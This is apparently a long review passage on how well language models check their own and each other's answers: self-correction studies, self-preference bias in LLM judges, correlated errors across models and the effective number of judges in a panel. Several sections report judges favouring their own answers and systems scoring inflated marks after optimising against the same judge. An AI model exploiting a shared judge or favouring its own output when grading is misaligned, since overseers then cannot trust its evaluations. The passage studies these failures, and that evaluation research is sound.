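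Without the answer key, GPT-3.5 kept its first answer to about three quarters of the GSM8K questions. When it changed an answer, it more often replaced a right answer with a wrong one than the reverse. The evidence for GPT-4 is weaker because Huang and colleagues tested it on only 200 questions per benchmark (100 for HotpotQA), so a drop from 82% to 80% is a difference of four questions. With GPT-4-Turbo and a more neutral request to verify the answer, the loss after two rounds shrank to one question in 200 on both GSM8K and CommonSenseQA. None of the three wordings they tried on that model improved its accuracy, so for the stronger models it is safer to conclude that reviewing their answers didn't help than that it did harm.

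Two other comparisons had made self-correction look more effective than it was. The Self-Refine paper had reported a rise from 44% to 67% on a constrained writing task, but the method's review prompt contained instructions that the original prompt lacked. When Huang and colleagues moved those instructions into the original prompt, the first answers scored 81.8% and self-correction lowered the score to 75.1%. The number of responses a method uses also matters. A debate among copies of GPT-3.5 that used nine responses scored 83.0% on GSM8K, while a majority vote among nine separate answers scored 88.2%.

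### A program in the checker's place

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024), in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*, tested GPT-4 on problems whose solutions a short program can check without error. In Game of 24, the player combines four numbers by arithmetic to make 24. In graph colouring, the solver colours points so that no two linked points match. In Blocksworld, the solver plans how to rearrange blocks, and Mystery Blocksworld is the same task with the names disguised. GPT-4 proposed a solution, and either GPT-4 or the program checked it. If the checker rejected it, GPT-4 tried again, for up to 15 rounds. The researchers used 100 problems of each kind and measured GPT-4's error rates as a checker on larger sets of proposed solutions.

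| Task | One answer | GPT-4 checks itself | Program checks | GPT-4 accepts correct solutions | GPT-4 accepts wrong solutions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Game of 24 | 5% | 3% | 36% | 79% | 10% |
| Graph colouring | 16% | 2% | 38% | 4% | 7% |
| Blocksworld | 40% | 55% | 60% | 85% | 19% |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4% | 0% | 10% | 3% | 1% |

GPT-4's verdicts on graph colourings were right 72% of the time because it rejected nearly all of them and most were wrong. The verdicts carried no useful information, since GPT-4 accepted correct colourings slightly less often than wrong ones. Youden's J, the difference between the two acceptance rates, was about −0.02. In the loop, GPT-4 therefore discarded good solutions and ended on later, worse ones.

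In Game of 24, the verdicts were informative, with a J of 0.69, but correct solutions were rare. If 5 of 100 first answers were correct, a checker with GPT-4's error rates would accept 4 of them and about 10 of the 95 wrong ones, so most accepted answers would still be wrong. In Blocksworld, it would accept about 34 of 40 correct plans and 11 of 60 wrong ones, and the self-checking loop did beat a single answer there.

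The content of the criticism mattered less than the verdict. When GPT-4 answered the same question up to 15 times with no feedback, and the program picked out any correct solution, the scores were 28%, 40%, 68% and 9%. Blocksworld is again an exception, because naming the first faulty step raised the result from 60% to 87%. Majority voting, which had worked well on GSM8K, barely changed any of the scores. This is unsurprising for problems with many correct solutions, since a vote counts identical answers and correct ones can differ.

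### A reasoning model checks itself

GPT-4 and GPT-3.5 came before reasoning models, which write long working before they answer and often recheck steps on the way. In *Self-Trained Verification for Training- and Test-Time Self-Improvement*, Wu and Raghunathan (2026) tested one reasoning model, Qwen3-8B, in a similar loop of up to 20 rounds. They used about 300 difficult maths problems. The model had previously failed half of them in all 32 attempts and solved the other half less than a fifth of the time. They ran the loop 32 times on each problem.

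The model, which had no special training as a checker, gave its solutions higher scores over successive rounds while their accuracy stagnated. Further rounds did not make an accepted solution more likely to be right. Self-checking changed accuracy from 1.5% to 2.1% on the hardest questions in a science set, and from 11.5% to 11.4% on a somewhat easier group.

Wu and Raghunathan then replaced the model's verdicts with true ones but kept its written criticism. On the less extreme maths problems, this criticism raised final accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a bare notice that the solution seemed wrong. The model's criticism could therefore be useful once something else had established that a solution was wrong. The same model also found flaws more reliably when given a reference solution, much as GPT-4 had graded maths better with one in 2023. After training on criticism written this way,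 which required reference solutions, the model reached 21.0% and 42.4% on the two groups of science questions, so its size had not held it back.

Qwen3-8B is far smaller than the leading models of late 2026, and it usually fails the problems used here. The result is therefore weak evidence of how well a frontier model would check routine work.

### Why a second look is not always circular

Huang and colleagues ask why a model that can correct itself does not give the right answer in the first place. One reply is that checking an answer can be a different and easier task than finding one. For example, a solver may have to search through many combinations to colour a graph, but it can check a colouring by confirming that the two ends of each link have different colours. A mistake made during the search may not be repeated during the check.

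Another reply is that a single answer does not reveal everything a model encodes, so further computation can use information that one sample missed. On GSM8K, for example, a majority vote over nine answers was right more often than a single answer. Similarly, GPT-6.1 listed the shapes correctly but then gave the wrong counts, and counting the items in its list would have given the right total.

Both replies are consistent with the two-world argument, which allows that a second pass can improve the answers. A self-check also need not be a "no-lose investigation" like Roxanne's, since the model can reject its own answer. It remains an open question whether the model is more likely to reject a wrong answer than a right one.

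Song, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Mind the Gap*, turn that question into a measurement. They sample many answers from a model, let the same model score them, discard those with low scores and compare the accuracy before and after. The difference is the generation–verification gap:

gap = accuracy of the answers that pass − accuracy of all the answers

Take one question on which a share a of the model's answers is correct. If the model accepts correct answers at rate s and wrong ones at rate f, then

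gap = as / (as + (1 − a)f) − a = a(1 − a)(s − f) / (as + (1 − a)f)

With a at 0.4, s at 0.9 and f at 0.3, filtering raises accuracy from 40% to 67%, a gap of 27 points. The gap has the same sign as s − f, which is Youden's J again. However good the checker, the gap is zero when a is 0 or 1, because a filter can only choose among answers the model has produced. A model that is already right 99% of the time can gain at most one point, so Song and colleagues also report a relative gap, which divides the gain on each question by the largest gain possible. In this example, the relative gap is 26.7/60, or 44%.

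Measuring the gap takes true labels, so a developer without them can use self-checking but cannot find out whether it works.

### Where the gap vanishes

Song and colleagues measured the gap on untuned models of up to 72 billion parameters, sampling 128 answers per question. On school maths, the medium and large models had a positive gap when they wrote out a justification before scoring. The smallest models mostly had no positive gap, although they solved some of the problems. Every model most often gave its own answers 10 out of 10.

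The method of asking for a verdict also made a difference. For the largest Qwen-2 model, three methods gave gaps between 2.1 and 2.5 points. Keeping only the answers that passed all three gave a gap of 3.7 points, so the methods' errors did not overlap completely, even though the same model produced every verdict.

On 3,610 trivia questions, the gap was below one point for every Qwen-2 model, including one that answered 41% correctly. Song and colleagues suggest that a model either has the fact or lacks it, so checking adds nothing. On Sudoku, Qwen-2 models of up to 7 billion parameters had a gap of about zero, even though a finished 4-by-4 grid is easy to check. The 72-billion-parameter model went from 9% to 26%. These results agree with GPT-4's failure on graph colouring. A model can fail at a check that is easy in principle, because it still has to carry out the check without inventing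 links or misreading a row.

Davidson, Surina and Gulcehre (2026), in *The Future of Facts*, do find a gap between recognising facts and stating them, largely because the models had to reject errors supplied to them rather than their own. They asked GPT 5.4 and Gemini 3 models to state stock-index closing prices, basketball scores and winning lottery numbers from 2002 to 2024, and also to accept the true value and reject an altered one. The models could do neither for the most obscure facts, could recognise but not state the true value for somewhat better-covered facts, and could do both for well-covered facts. In a companion experiment with invented facts, all eight open models learned to recognise a fact before they could state it.

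The wrong values in those tests came from the researchers. A model whose best guess for the date of a 1921 event is 1912 may well reject a suggested date of 1850 but still accept 1912, which is the error a self-check would have to catch. Song and colleagues tested models on the models' own answers, so their near-zero figure is more relevant to self-checking, though it comes from 2024 models.

Davidson and colleagues also found that when they trained the open models on a new answer to an old question, the models began to give the new answer but still accepted the old one. A self-check that relies on recognition would let an outdated answer through.

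### Self-preference and the win rate

A judge that compares its own answer with another model's may also show self-preference, a tendency to favour its own answers. Researchers usually test for this by showing the judge both answers in both orders, without model names, and recording how often it picks its own. The raw win rate cannot measure bias, because a model that writes better answers should win more often.

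Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, separate the two with a simple model. Let δ be the true difference in quality and b the judge's bias towards itself. The probability that the judge picks its own answer is

σ(δ + b), where σ(x) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x))

An unbiased judge would pick it with probability σ(δ). Their DBG score is the judge's win rate under its own judgments minus its win rate under "gold" judgments, which are the majority verdicts of three models from other families.

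In one comparison, Qwen2.5-72B and Llama-3.1-70B each judged their own answers against the other's. Qwen gave its own answers a win rate of 52.3%, slightly below the 54.5% they received from the gold judgments, so it did not show favouritism. Llama gave its own answers 50%, compared with 45.5% from the gold judgments, so it was biased towards them.

The same trap appears with reasoning models. QwQ-32B awarded itself 93.0% of the wins against Llama, and its win rate under the gold judgments was 92.4%, a difference of 3 answers in 500. A reasoning version of Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1 awarded itself only 53.8%, but this was 4.8 points above the gold figure. The two DBG scores, 0.6 and 4.8 points, differ by a factor of eight, which exaggerates the contrast because a win rate already near 100% has little room to rise. If every pair had the same quality gap, the scores would correspond to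 values of b of about 0.09 and 0.19, a ratio of about two.

The gold judgments are themselves model-graded. On 100 pairs, one model's win rate was 66% under these judgments and 63% under human annotators' judgments, but the two sets of judgments agreed on only 74 of the pairs. Errors in opposite directions can cancel in an overall win rate, but not in a measure that depends on which particular answers were worse.

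### Justified and harmful votes

Barzdukas, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Breaking the Mirror*, call a judge's vote for its own answer legitimate when the gold judges agree and illegitimate when they prefer the other answer. Suppose two judges each compare their own answers with a rival's on 100 questions, and each judge's answer is truly better on 60 of them.

| | Judge C | Judge D |
|---|---|---|
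| Votes for itself, where its answer is better (60 pairs) | 54 | 42 |
| Votes for itself, where the rival's is better (40 pairs) | 10 | 22 |
| Win rate it gives itself | 64% | 64% |
| Excess over the true win rate | 4 points | 4 points |
| Share of the rival's 40 better answers it votes against | 25% | 55% |

Judge C casts 54 justified votes for itself and 10 harmful ones. Judge D has the same win rate and the same excess, but casts 22 harmful votes, which are mostly offset by 18 cases in which it did not choose its own better answer. A DBG score near zero can therefore mean that the judge is fair or that it makes many errors in both directions.

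Even Judge D's 55% need not come from favouritism. A judge that cannot identify the better answer and picks at random will choose its own worse answer half the time. Judges are especially likely to have this difficulty on questions they have just got wrong.

### Swapping in another model's wrong answer

Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, built a control for this. They took cases where the judge's own answer was wrong or inferior and recorded the probability that the judge voted for it. Then they replaced that answer with another model's wrong or inferior answer to the same question and recorded the probability that the judge voted for the replacement. They counted as self-preference only the amount by which the first probability exceeded the second.

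Across 37,448 evaluation pairs, only 10.4% of the self-preference measured in earlier set-ups exceeded the control. About half of the experiments lost statistical significance, and 44% showed no bias or a negative one. When GPT-4 judged news summaries from the XSUM data set, it gave its own weaker summaries a 47% chance of winning, 23 percentage points less than it gave other models' weaker summaries.

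The control also resolves a disagreement about model size. Chen and colleagues had found that bias shrinks as models grow. A Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters had a DBG score of 41.7 points, while one with 14 billion scored 2.1. On the same benchmark, Roytburg and colleagues found that the smaller model voted for its own inferior answers 49.8% of the time, which is close to chance, and for other models' inferior answers just as often. When a weak model is compared with a much stronger one, choosing at random gives the weak model far more wins than it deserves, which produces a high DBG score without any favouritism. The 14-billion-parameter model voted for its own inferior answers only 24.9% of the time, but that was 9.2 points above the control.

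MMLU shows the same pattern more strongly. Larger models cast fewer harmful votes, but authorship accounts for more of the votes that remain. Between the 3-billion-parameter and 72-billion-parameter versions of Qwen2.5, the expected number of votes for the judge's own wrong answers fell from about 93 to 31, mainly because the larger model had fewer wrong answers to vote for. The number above the control rose from about 5 to 10.

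Few judges are therefore close to the 10.4% average. On MATH-500, a set of competition problems, the control removed 99% of the measured bias on average, but that average includes models with a negative excess. Qwen2.5-72B kept an excess of 20 points, though that figure is based on only 20 questions. The control's substitute answer may also be better or worse than the judge's own in ways the labels don't capture, and on open-ended tasks the labels come from other models. If the substitute comes from a similar model, the judge may favour it too, and the subtraction would then remove some real bias.

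Evidence that some self-preference is real also comes from image captions. Koyama, Wada and colleagues (2026), in *MLLM-as-a-Judge Exhibits Model Preference Bias*, had 12 models caption 4,500 images and score every caption without gold labels, producing about 1.3 million scores. They put each judge's scores on a common scale to remove differences in strictness, then did the same for each caption writer to remove differences in quality. After these adjustments, all 12 models scored their own captions higher than the other judges did on average. If each model had been equally likely to score its own captions above or below that average, the chance of this result would be about 1 in 4,000. Random errors of judgment would not consistently favour a model's own captions, but a shared style might. When Chen and colleagues had a third model rewrite both sides' answers in a single style, one Llama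 model's DBG score fell from 18.7 points to 7.2.

Telling a judge about its bias toward its own answers seems to be a poor remedy. Barzdukas and colleagues tried this on one small Llama model that judged news summaries, and the reminder corrected none of its harmful votes and reversed all of its justified ones. Adding a fixed pattern to the model's internal activations reversed up to 97% of the harmful votes. But the best version still reversed 47% of the justified votes, and another reversed 93%. Pushing votes away from the judge's own answer does not make the judge better at identifying the right one.

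A developer's remedy for harmful votes depends on their cause. If a judge favours its own text, replacing it with another judge of equal skill may solve the problem. If it cannot distinguish good answers from bad ones on hard questions, an equally skilled replacement will make about as many errors. Whatever the cause, the wrong answers get through, and the control does not lower the judge's false-positive rate.

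### Models' reports against employees' work

Most of these experiments use short answers and models that are now old. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) tests recent models on tasks that staff at the research group Epoch AI carry out regularly, such as graphic design and planning research projects. The models have to gather context and use tools, and Epoch grades the results by the standards it expects of human work. In October 2026 the two leading models, Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra, averaged 65%.

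*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, November 2026) covers six models, including the two in its title. None met the employee standard, not even the two that top Epoch's own capabilities index.

Tasks like these could also test self-preference by having a model compare its own report with better work by an employee. Choosing its own report would be harmful, but the cause would still be unclear. The model might have left out the main point and then, as judge, failed to notice the omission. If so, it might rate an equally flawed report by another model just as highly, and only testing it on such reports could distinguish this from self-preference.

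## Tests on fixed answers: models judging other models

A model that grades another model's answers cannot favour its own, but it may still share the errors of the model that wrote them. Whether it is an independent check therefore depends on how often the two models make the same mistakes.

### Agreement on wrong answers

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025), in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, studied more than 350 models, most of them through their recorded answers on two public leaderboards. They measured how often two models chose the same option when both were wrong. On the Helm leaderboard, each question has three wrong options, so two models picking among them at random would agree a third of the time, but the models studied agreed 60% of the time. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, where most questions have ten options, the models agreed 42% of the time, against 13% for random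 picks.

Random picking sets the baseline too low, because some wrong options are more tempting than others. Suppose one wrong option attracts 70% of those who miss a question and the other two attract 20% and 10%. Two models that err independently will then agree on 0.7² + 0.2² + 0.1², or 54%, of their shared misses. *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models* (2026) corrects for this by estimating the baseline for each pair of models from how often the other models' wrong answers to the same question coincide. The cause of the agreement matters little to someone who relies on a judge, though, because a judge misled by the same tempting option as the model it grades will accept the error.

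Models from the same company agreed on wrong answers somewhat more often than models from different companies, but accuracy mattered more. In Kim and colleagues' regression for Helm, two models of average accuracy from different companies have an expected agreement of 60%. If both are one standard deviation more accurate than average, it is 74%. Sharing a company adds two points. A developer who picks a rival company's strongest model as a judge may therefore get a judge that shares more of the system's errors than a weaker one would.

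### The judge as a ceiling

Kim and colleagues also used the most accurate model of each company as a judge, with its own answers as the key. The judges overrated most models weaker than themselves and underrated stronger ones. This follows from how such a judge awards marks. It wrongly gives credit when both models choose the same wrong answer, and wrongly withholds it when the other model is right and the judge is not:

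judged accuracy − true accuracy = share of questions with the same wrong answer − share where only the other model is right

Take a judge that is right on 80% of the questions and agrees with each other model on 60% of their shared misses.

| | Weak model | Strong model | Perfect model |
|---|---|---|---|
| True accuracy | 60% | 90% | 100% |
| Right where the judge is right | 55% | 77% | 80% |
| Right where the judge is wrong | 5% | 13% | 20% |
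| Same wrong answer as the judge | 9% | 4.2% | 0% |
| Judged accuracy | 64% | 81.2% | 80% |

The judge reduces a 30-point difference between the weak and strong models to 17 points. It ranks the perfect model below one that makes some of the judge's own mistakes, and it would give a copy of itself 100%.

Part of this pattern comes from using the judge's own answers as the answer key. A judge that reads full solutions can grade more accurately than it answers if it has a generation–verification gap, but many of the models Song and colleagues tested had almost no gap on trivia questions and small puzzles.

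The same concern arises in evaluating search engines, where models increasingly decide which documents are relevant to a query. *LLM-Evaluation Tropes* (Dietz, Zendel and colleagues, 2025) cites Ian Soboroff's warning that a model which writes the relevance labels becomes "a ceiling on performance". A system gets no credit for finding a useful document that the model doesn't recognise as relevant.

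Dietz and colleagues tested what happens when a system uses the same judge that grades it. They took the entries to a 2024 search competition and reordered each system's results with Umbrela, a tool that asks a language model to rate relevance. The reordering improved the results according to human raters. But when Umbrela also did the grading, twelve of the reordered systems scored above 0.95 out of 1, while human ratings put the same systems between 0.68 and 0.72. Umbrela and the human raters disagreed about which system was better in 18% of pairs, more than twice as often as before the reordering. Umbrela's ratings contained information about relevance, but once the systems had used that information, Umbrela could no longer measure their remaining errors.

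### Similar models get higher marks

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, tested whether judges favour models that resemble them. Their measure of similarity, called CAPA, starts from how often two models would choose the same option if each drew its answer from its own probabilities. It then subtracts the agreement expected from two independent models of the same accuracy, and divides by the most that agreement could exceed this expected level:

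similarity = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement)

For one question, the observed agreement is the sum, over the options, of the first model's probability times the second's. The measure uses the average over all questions. With a₁ and a₂ for the average probability that each model gives to the correct option,

expected agreement = a₁a₂ + (1 − a₁)(1 − a₂) × average of 1/(number of options − 1)

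The first term covers agreement on correct answers and the second covers agreement on wrong ones. If a₁ is 0.8, a₂ is 0.7 and every question has four options, the expected agreement is 0.56 + 0.02 = 0.58. An observed agreement of 0.75 gives a similarity of 0.17/0.42, or about 0.40. Two models with independent errors would score 0. The formula assumes wrong answers are spread evenly over the wrong options, so tempting wrong options raise the similarity here too.

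Goel and colleagues had nine models judge the answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions from MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU. The models answered in their own words, and the judges had no reference solutions. The researchers measured similarity and accuracy separately, by giving the models the same questions in multiple-choice form. In one case, Qwen2.5-72B marked as correct 71% of the answers from Qwen2.5-7B, a smaller model from the same family, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B. On the multiple-choice questions, Qwen2.5-7B was right 41% of the time and Llama-3.1-70B 51%.

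More accurate models tend to resemble a good judge simply by being right, so Goel and colleagues controlled for accuracy. The remaining correlation between similarity and the judge's marks ranged from 0.35 to 0.65 and was statistically significant for all nine judges. Squaring those figures gives the share of the differences in marks that similarity accounted for and accuracy didn't explain, which was 12% to 42% of what remained after the control. The control isn't perfect, since a model may do better in free text than its multiple-choice accuracy suggests, and nobody varied similarity while keeping everything else fixed. Still, excluding a judge's own answers from a ranking doesn't remove this kind of favouritism.

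The same researchers found a benefit from using dissimilar models in training. They fine-tuned small models for each task, then trained larger models on the small models' labels. Across 12 pairs of models and 15 tasks, the larger models' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, although the small models averaged only 79.2%. The larger models gained more when the small models were less similar to them. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, or −0.35 after controlling for the accuracy gap between the two models.

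One explanation is that a supervisor unlike its student knows things the student does not, and so has more to add than a similar supervisor would. Goel and colleagues looked at test questions that the supervisor got right but the student got wrong even after training on true labels. Students trained on the supervisor's labels answered 42% of these correctly, so they had learned something from the supervisor that they had not learned from the true labels.

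Goel and colleagues grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared models from different developers within each group. Models in the more accurate groups were more similar to each other, which is discouraging if dissimilar judges are more useful. Harder questions raised similarity only slightly, so difficulty explains little of the trend.

### The effective number of judges

Developers often use several judges in the hope that their errors will cancel out, but correlation between those errors limits how far this can work. Suppose each judge's verdict on a question is scored 1 if it is wrong and 0 if it is right. Suppose also that all k judges' scores have the same variance v and that every pair of judges' scores has the same correlation r.

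1. The variance of a sum is the sum of all the variances and covariances. There are k variances of v and k(k − 1) covariances of rv.
2. The average divides the sum by k, so its variance is (kv + k(k − 1)rv)/k², which simplifies to v(1 + (k − 1)r)/k.
3. The average of n judges with uncorrelated errors has a variance of v/n.
4. Setting the two equal gives the effective number of judges:

n = k / (1 + (k − 1)r)

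Leslie Kish published this adjustment in 1965 for surveys, where people from the same area tend to give similar answers. When the correlations differ between pairs, the formula uses their mean.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, applied it to nine models from seven families. They judged whether one sentence implies another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of the 1,000 sentence pairs, which came from a collection called MNLI, 100 people had given their own verdicts, and Kohli took the most common one as correct. The mean correlation between the models' errors was 0.391, so the effective number is

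9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 9 / 4.128 = 2.18

Adding judges with the same mean correlation barely helps. The effective number is 1.95 for five judges and 2.44 for 32, and it approaches 1/r, which is 2.56 here, as k grows. Halving the correlation would help more than adding any number of judges, since nine judges with a correlation of 0.2 have an effective number of about 3.5.

Judges from different companies were still not independent. Pairs of models from the same company had a correlation of about 0.44, compared with 0.39 for pairs from different companies, and the most correlated pair, at 0.60, was Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Asking the judges to reason step by step raised the mean correlation to 0.456 and lowered the panel's accuracy from 72.0% to 69.2%.

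Running the same judge repeatedly is no better, because its biases persist. *Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 judges and found that two already in commercial use had a test–retest reliability above 0.95 but were strongly biased by the order in which they saw the answers.

### How far the panel fell short

The effective number describes the variance of an average, not the accuracy of a vote. To measure the loss in accuracy, Kohli simulated a panel whose judges made independent errors. Each simulated judge had the real judge's error rates for each correct label, calculated separately for pairs with low, medium and high disagreement among people. On MNLI, the simulated majority was right 94% of the time and the real majority 72%, a shortfall of 22 percentage points. The shortfall was 14.0 points on SNLI and 7.6 on AlphaNLI, two similar data sets, and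 6.8 on RewardBench, where judges choose the better of two responses.

Unanimous verdicts were also less reliable than they seem. All nine judges agreed on 319 MNLI pairs and were right on 290 of them (90.9%), whereas independent judges would have been right on about 99.98% of their unanimous verdicts. Unanimous verdicts were still more reliable than split ones, on which the panel was right only 63.1% of the time.

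More elaborate voting methods recovered little of the shortfall. The table gives the percentage of correct verdicts.

| Method | MNLI | SNLI | AlphaNLI | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best single judge | 71.8 | 84.2 | 91.2 | 95.5 |
| Simple majority | 72.0 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
| Dawid–Skene estimates | 70.7 | 77.6 | 89.5 | 92.7 |
| Votes weighted by accuracy | 72.2 | 77.7 | 88.7 | 92.7 |
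| Votes weighted by error correlations | 72.4 | 78.4 | 86.2 | 94.1 |
| Simulated independent judges | 94.0 | 91.7 | 96.3 | 99.5 |

The Dawid–Skene method uses only the votes and assumes that the judges' errors are independent, which is not true of these judges. The two weighted methods used true labels to set their weights and still did worse than the best judge on three of the four data sets. Every judge was wrong on 51 of the MNLI pairs, so no method that chooses among their verdicts could have been right on more than 94.9% of the pairs.

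Chen (2026), in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?*, proves that this last limit is general and that correlations between pairs of models cannot reveal it. Suppose, for example, that three judges answer yes-or-no questions and each is wrong half the time. In the first case, either all three are right or exactly two are wrong, and the four possible patterns are equally common. In the second case, either all three are wrong or exactly one is, and the four possible patterns are again equally common. Every pair of judges has a correlation of zero in both cases, so the effective number is 3 in both, but the majority is right 25% of the time in the first case and 75% in the second.

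Chen measured how often 67 models from 21 providers all failed the same competition maths problem. They all failed on 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2%, more than twice the 2.3% predicted from their pairwise correlations. The estimate is rough because it rests on only 17 problems, and a problem with a wrong answer key would also count as a joint failure.

### Ten weak judges and three strong ones

*Agreement Overstates Evidence* (Hossain, Yousefi and Lim, September 2026) reports a somewhat higher effective number for similar panels. Its main panel had ten judges, made up of five small open models with two prompt styles each. They judged which response was better in each of 1,133 pairs. The mean correlation between their errors was 0.206, so the ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones.

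The lower correlation isn't a sign of a better panel. Hossain and colleagues also compared several panels on the same 400 pairs.

| Panel | Average accuracy of one judge | Mean correlation | Effective number | Accuracy of the majority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ten small-model judges | 63% | 0.18 | 3.75 | 60.3% |
| Three Gemini models | 87% | 0.42 | 1.64 | 88.2% |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92% | 0.56 | 1.41 | 93.3% |
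| Six frontier and five small models | 78% | 0.19 | 3.83 | 91.5% |

The three strong judges had the lowest effective number of independent votes but the most accurate majority. The ten small-model judges had an effective number more than twice as high, but their votes were not much better than coin tosses, and ties, which count as wrong, also lowered their score. The panel that mixed strong and weak judges had the highest effective number, but its majority was slightly less accurate than that of the three strong judges. On a second data set, about safety, the mixed panel did best, with 71.3% against 68.0%.

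The effective number matters more for judging how certain a result is. In the worst category of questions, Hossain and colleagues drew samples of 100 response pairs and tested whether the ten judges preferred one set of responses to the other. The difference was significant in 79% of the samples when the test treated the 1,000 votes as separate observations, but in only 52% when it counted each pair once. More than a quarter of the samples therefore produced a significant result only because the first test ignored the correlation. An evaluator can avoid this mistake by counting questions instead of votes, which doesn't require knowing the correlation.

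### Ambiguous questions and wrong labels

Some of the measured correlation between judges' errors may come from wrong labels. If a label is wrong, every judge that gives the right answer is marked wrong, so the judges appear to share an error.

Wrong labels inflate the apparent correlation between judges' errors most when the judges are accurate, since accurate judges make few errors of their own. Suppose 5% of the labels for a set of yes-or-no questions are wrong, and three judges each err independently on 3.3% of the questions. Each judge will seem to be right 92% of the time, and the apparent correlation between their errors will be 0.56. Hossain and colleagues report the same figures for their three frontier judges. In this example, the majority would seem to be right about 95% of the time. Hossain and colleagues observed 93.3%, a difference of only five or six pairs in 400.

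This shows only that wrong labels could produce the same numbers, not that the labels were wrong. Hossain and colleagues checked for the problem by flipping up to 10% of the labels at random, which moved the correlation only from 0.208 to 0.226. But they ran this check on the small-model judges, whose many real errors would hide the effect. Their response pairs also came from the second version of RewardBench, which Kohli avoided because models had supplied the reference labels for several of its categories. On the safety data, where the three judges had a correlation of 0.60 and an average accuracy of 71%, about a quarter of the labels would have to be wrong to explain the result. That is a lot for simple mistakes, although people disagree about which response is safer.

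Wrong labels might also explain part of the link between accuracy and agreement that Kim and colleagues found. When a question's answer key is wrong, two accurate models that both answer correctly count as agreeing on a wrong answer.

Kohli's data include 100 human verdicts for each sentence pair, which allows a more direct test. Of the 51 pairs on which all nine judges were wrong, 36 were in the third of the data where people disagreed most, and only 5 were in the third where they disagreed least. On average, 35 of the 100 people had chosen the panel's "wrong" answer. Many of these answers are better described as minority opinions than as errors. But on the 179 pairs where at least 80% of people agreed, the effective number was still only 2.67, so ambiguity is not the whole explanation.

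In *How Many Humans Are 32 LLM Judges Worth?*, Li, Yu and Li (2026) compared the share of 32 judges choosing each label with the share of the 100 people choosing it, rather than scoring the judges against one correct label. They then calculated how many randomly chosen people would estimate the human shares as well as the 32 judges did. The answer was between 2.3 and 3.75, depending on the data set. Extrapolating to an unlimited number of similar judges raised this only to between 2.4 and 4.0. A second measure, which reflects how varied the judges' deviations are but not how large, gave between 4.2 and 6.5.

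Judges with very different designs can make the same errors. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, tested Jev, a judge that gives a probability for each permitted verdict and writes no text. They compared the 84 wrong verdicts on which Jev was most confident with the verdicts of three ordinary language-model judges on the same answers. The three gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, compared with about 50% if their errors had been independent. But of the 72 confident errors on answers rated by several people, 62 were on answers where the raters disagreed. Rao and Callison-Burch suggest that the raters may also have followed conventions missing from the written criteria, and say their data are not enough to separate these explanations from shared training.

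Forecasts avoid disputes over labels because events determine the correct answers. In *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026), GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini each forecast the outcomes of 568 questions. Their errors had a mean correlation of 0.77, which makes the three models worth about 1.2 forecasters with uncorrelated errors. The paper gives a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 for correlations between human forecasters' errors. Unpredictable events also make errors coincide, which limits what this comparison shows. Two people who give heads a 50% chance on every coin toss will have identical errors, even if they have never met. A fair comparison would need people and models to forecast the same questions.

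### Human panels and average judges

People's errors are correlated too. Kohli estimated that ten human labels per sentence pair were equivalent to 5.8 independent ones on MNLI, 4.8 on SNLI and 4.0 on AlphaNLI. That is roughly twice the figure for the models, but well below ten. The estimate overstates how independent people's errors are, because Kohli drew the labels at random from the pooled verdicts, which removes the effect of any habits that particular annotators have across many questions, and because the same pool of people decided which answers were correct.

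The human figures also show that a panel can have a low effective number and still be right. On MNLI, they imply a correlation of about 0.08, which would make a panel of all 100 annotators equivalent to about 11 independent people. Yet the majority of those 100 is always right, because it defines the correct answer. The correlation comes entirely from some questions being harder than others, and a large panel can overcome that if most people still get the hard questions right. The models' low effective number would therefore not be enough to show that their panel is unreliable. The 22-point shortfall is better evidence, because the simulation partly accounted for difficulty. When Kohli accounted for it more finely, with ten levels of human disagreement instead of three, difficulty still explained only 13.5% of the shortfall on MNLI.

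Earlier results had been more favourable to panels. In *Replacing Judges with Juries*, Verga, Hofstätter and colleagues (2024) combined three small models from different companies and compared the panel's verdicts with those of human annotators. On three sets of factual questions, the panel agreed with the annotators more closely than GPT-4 did, at less than a seventh of the cost. It also narrowly beat each of its members on two of the three sets. The judges were given a reference answer, so their task was mostly to decide whether two answers meant the same thing. GPT-4 did badly partly because it did not simply accept the reference as correct. On one data set, a prompt telling it not to overthink raised its agreement score (Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance) from 0.63 to 0.73, close to the panel's 0.76.

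Kohli's results fit with these when the panel is compared with the average judge instead of the best one. On MNLI, the nine judges averaged 67.5% accuracy. The majority vote gained 4.5 points over picking a judge at random, but only 0.2 points over the best judge. Finding the best judge requires true labels, so a panel is a reasonable choice for someone who has none, at least when no system is training against it. The panel protects against picking a bad judge, but it provides less evidence than the same number of independent votes would. If it is no more accurate than the system it grades, it still can't reduce the number of true labels needed by more than half.

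An evaluator with some labels can choose a better panel. Li and colleagues started from the five or seven most accurate judges and swapped out one or two of them. In all eight comparisons, they found a swap that made the majority vote 0.1 to 1.1 points more accurate and raised the panel's effective size by 25% to 56%. The judges they removed were among the six most accurate, and the replacements ranked between 15th and 32nd. They chose and scored the panels on the same questions, so the gains in accuracy could shrink or vanish on new ones. The gains in effective size are much larger and come from dropping strong judges that mostly duplicated one another's errors.

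## Training experiments: reward from a model's own confidence or votes

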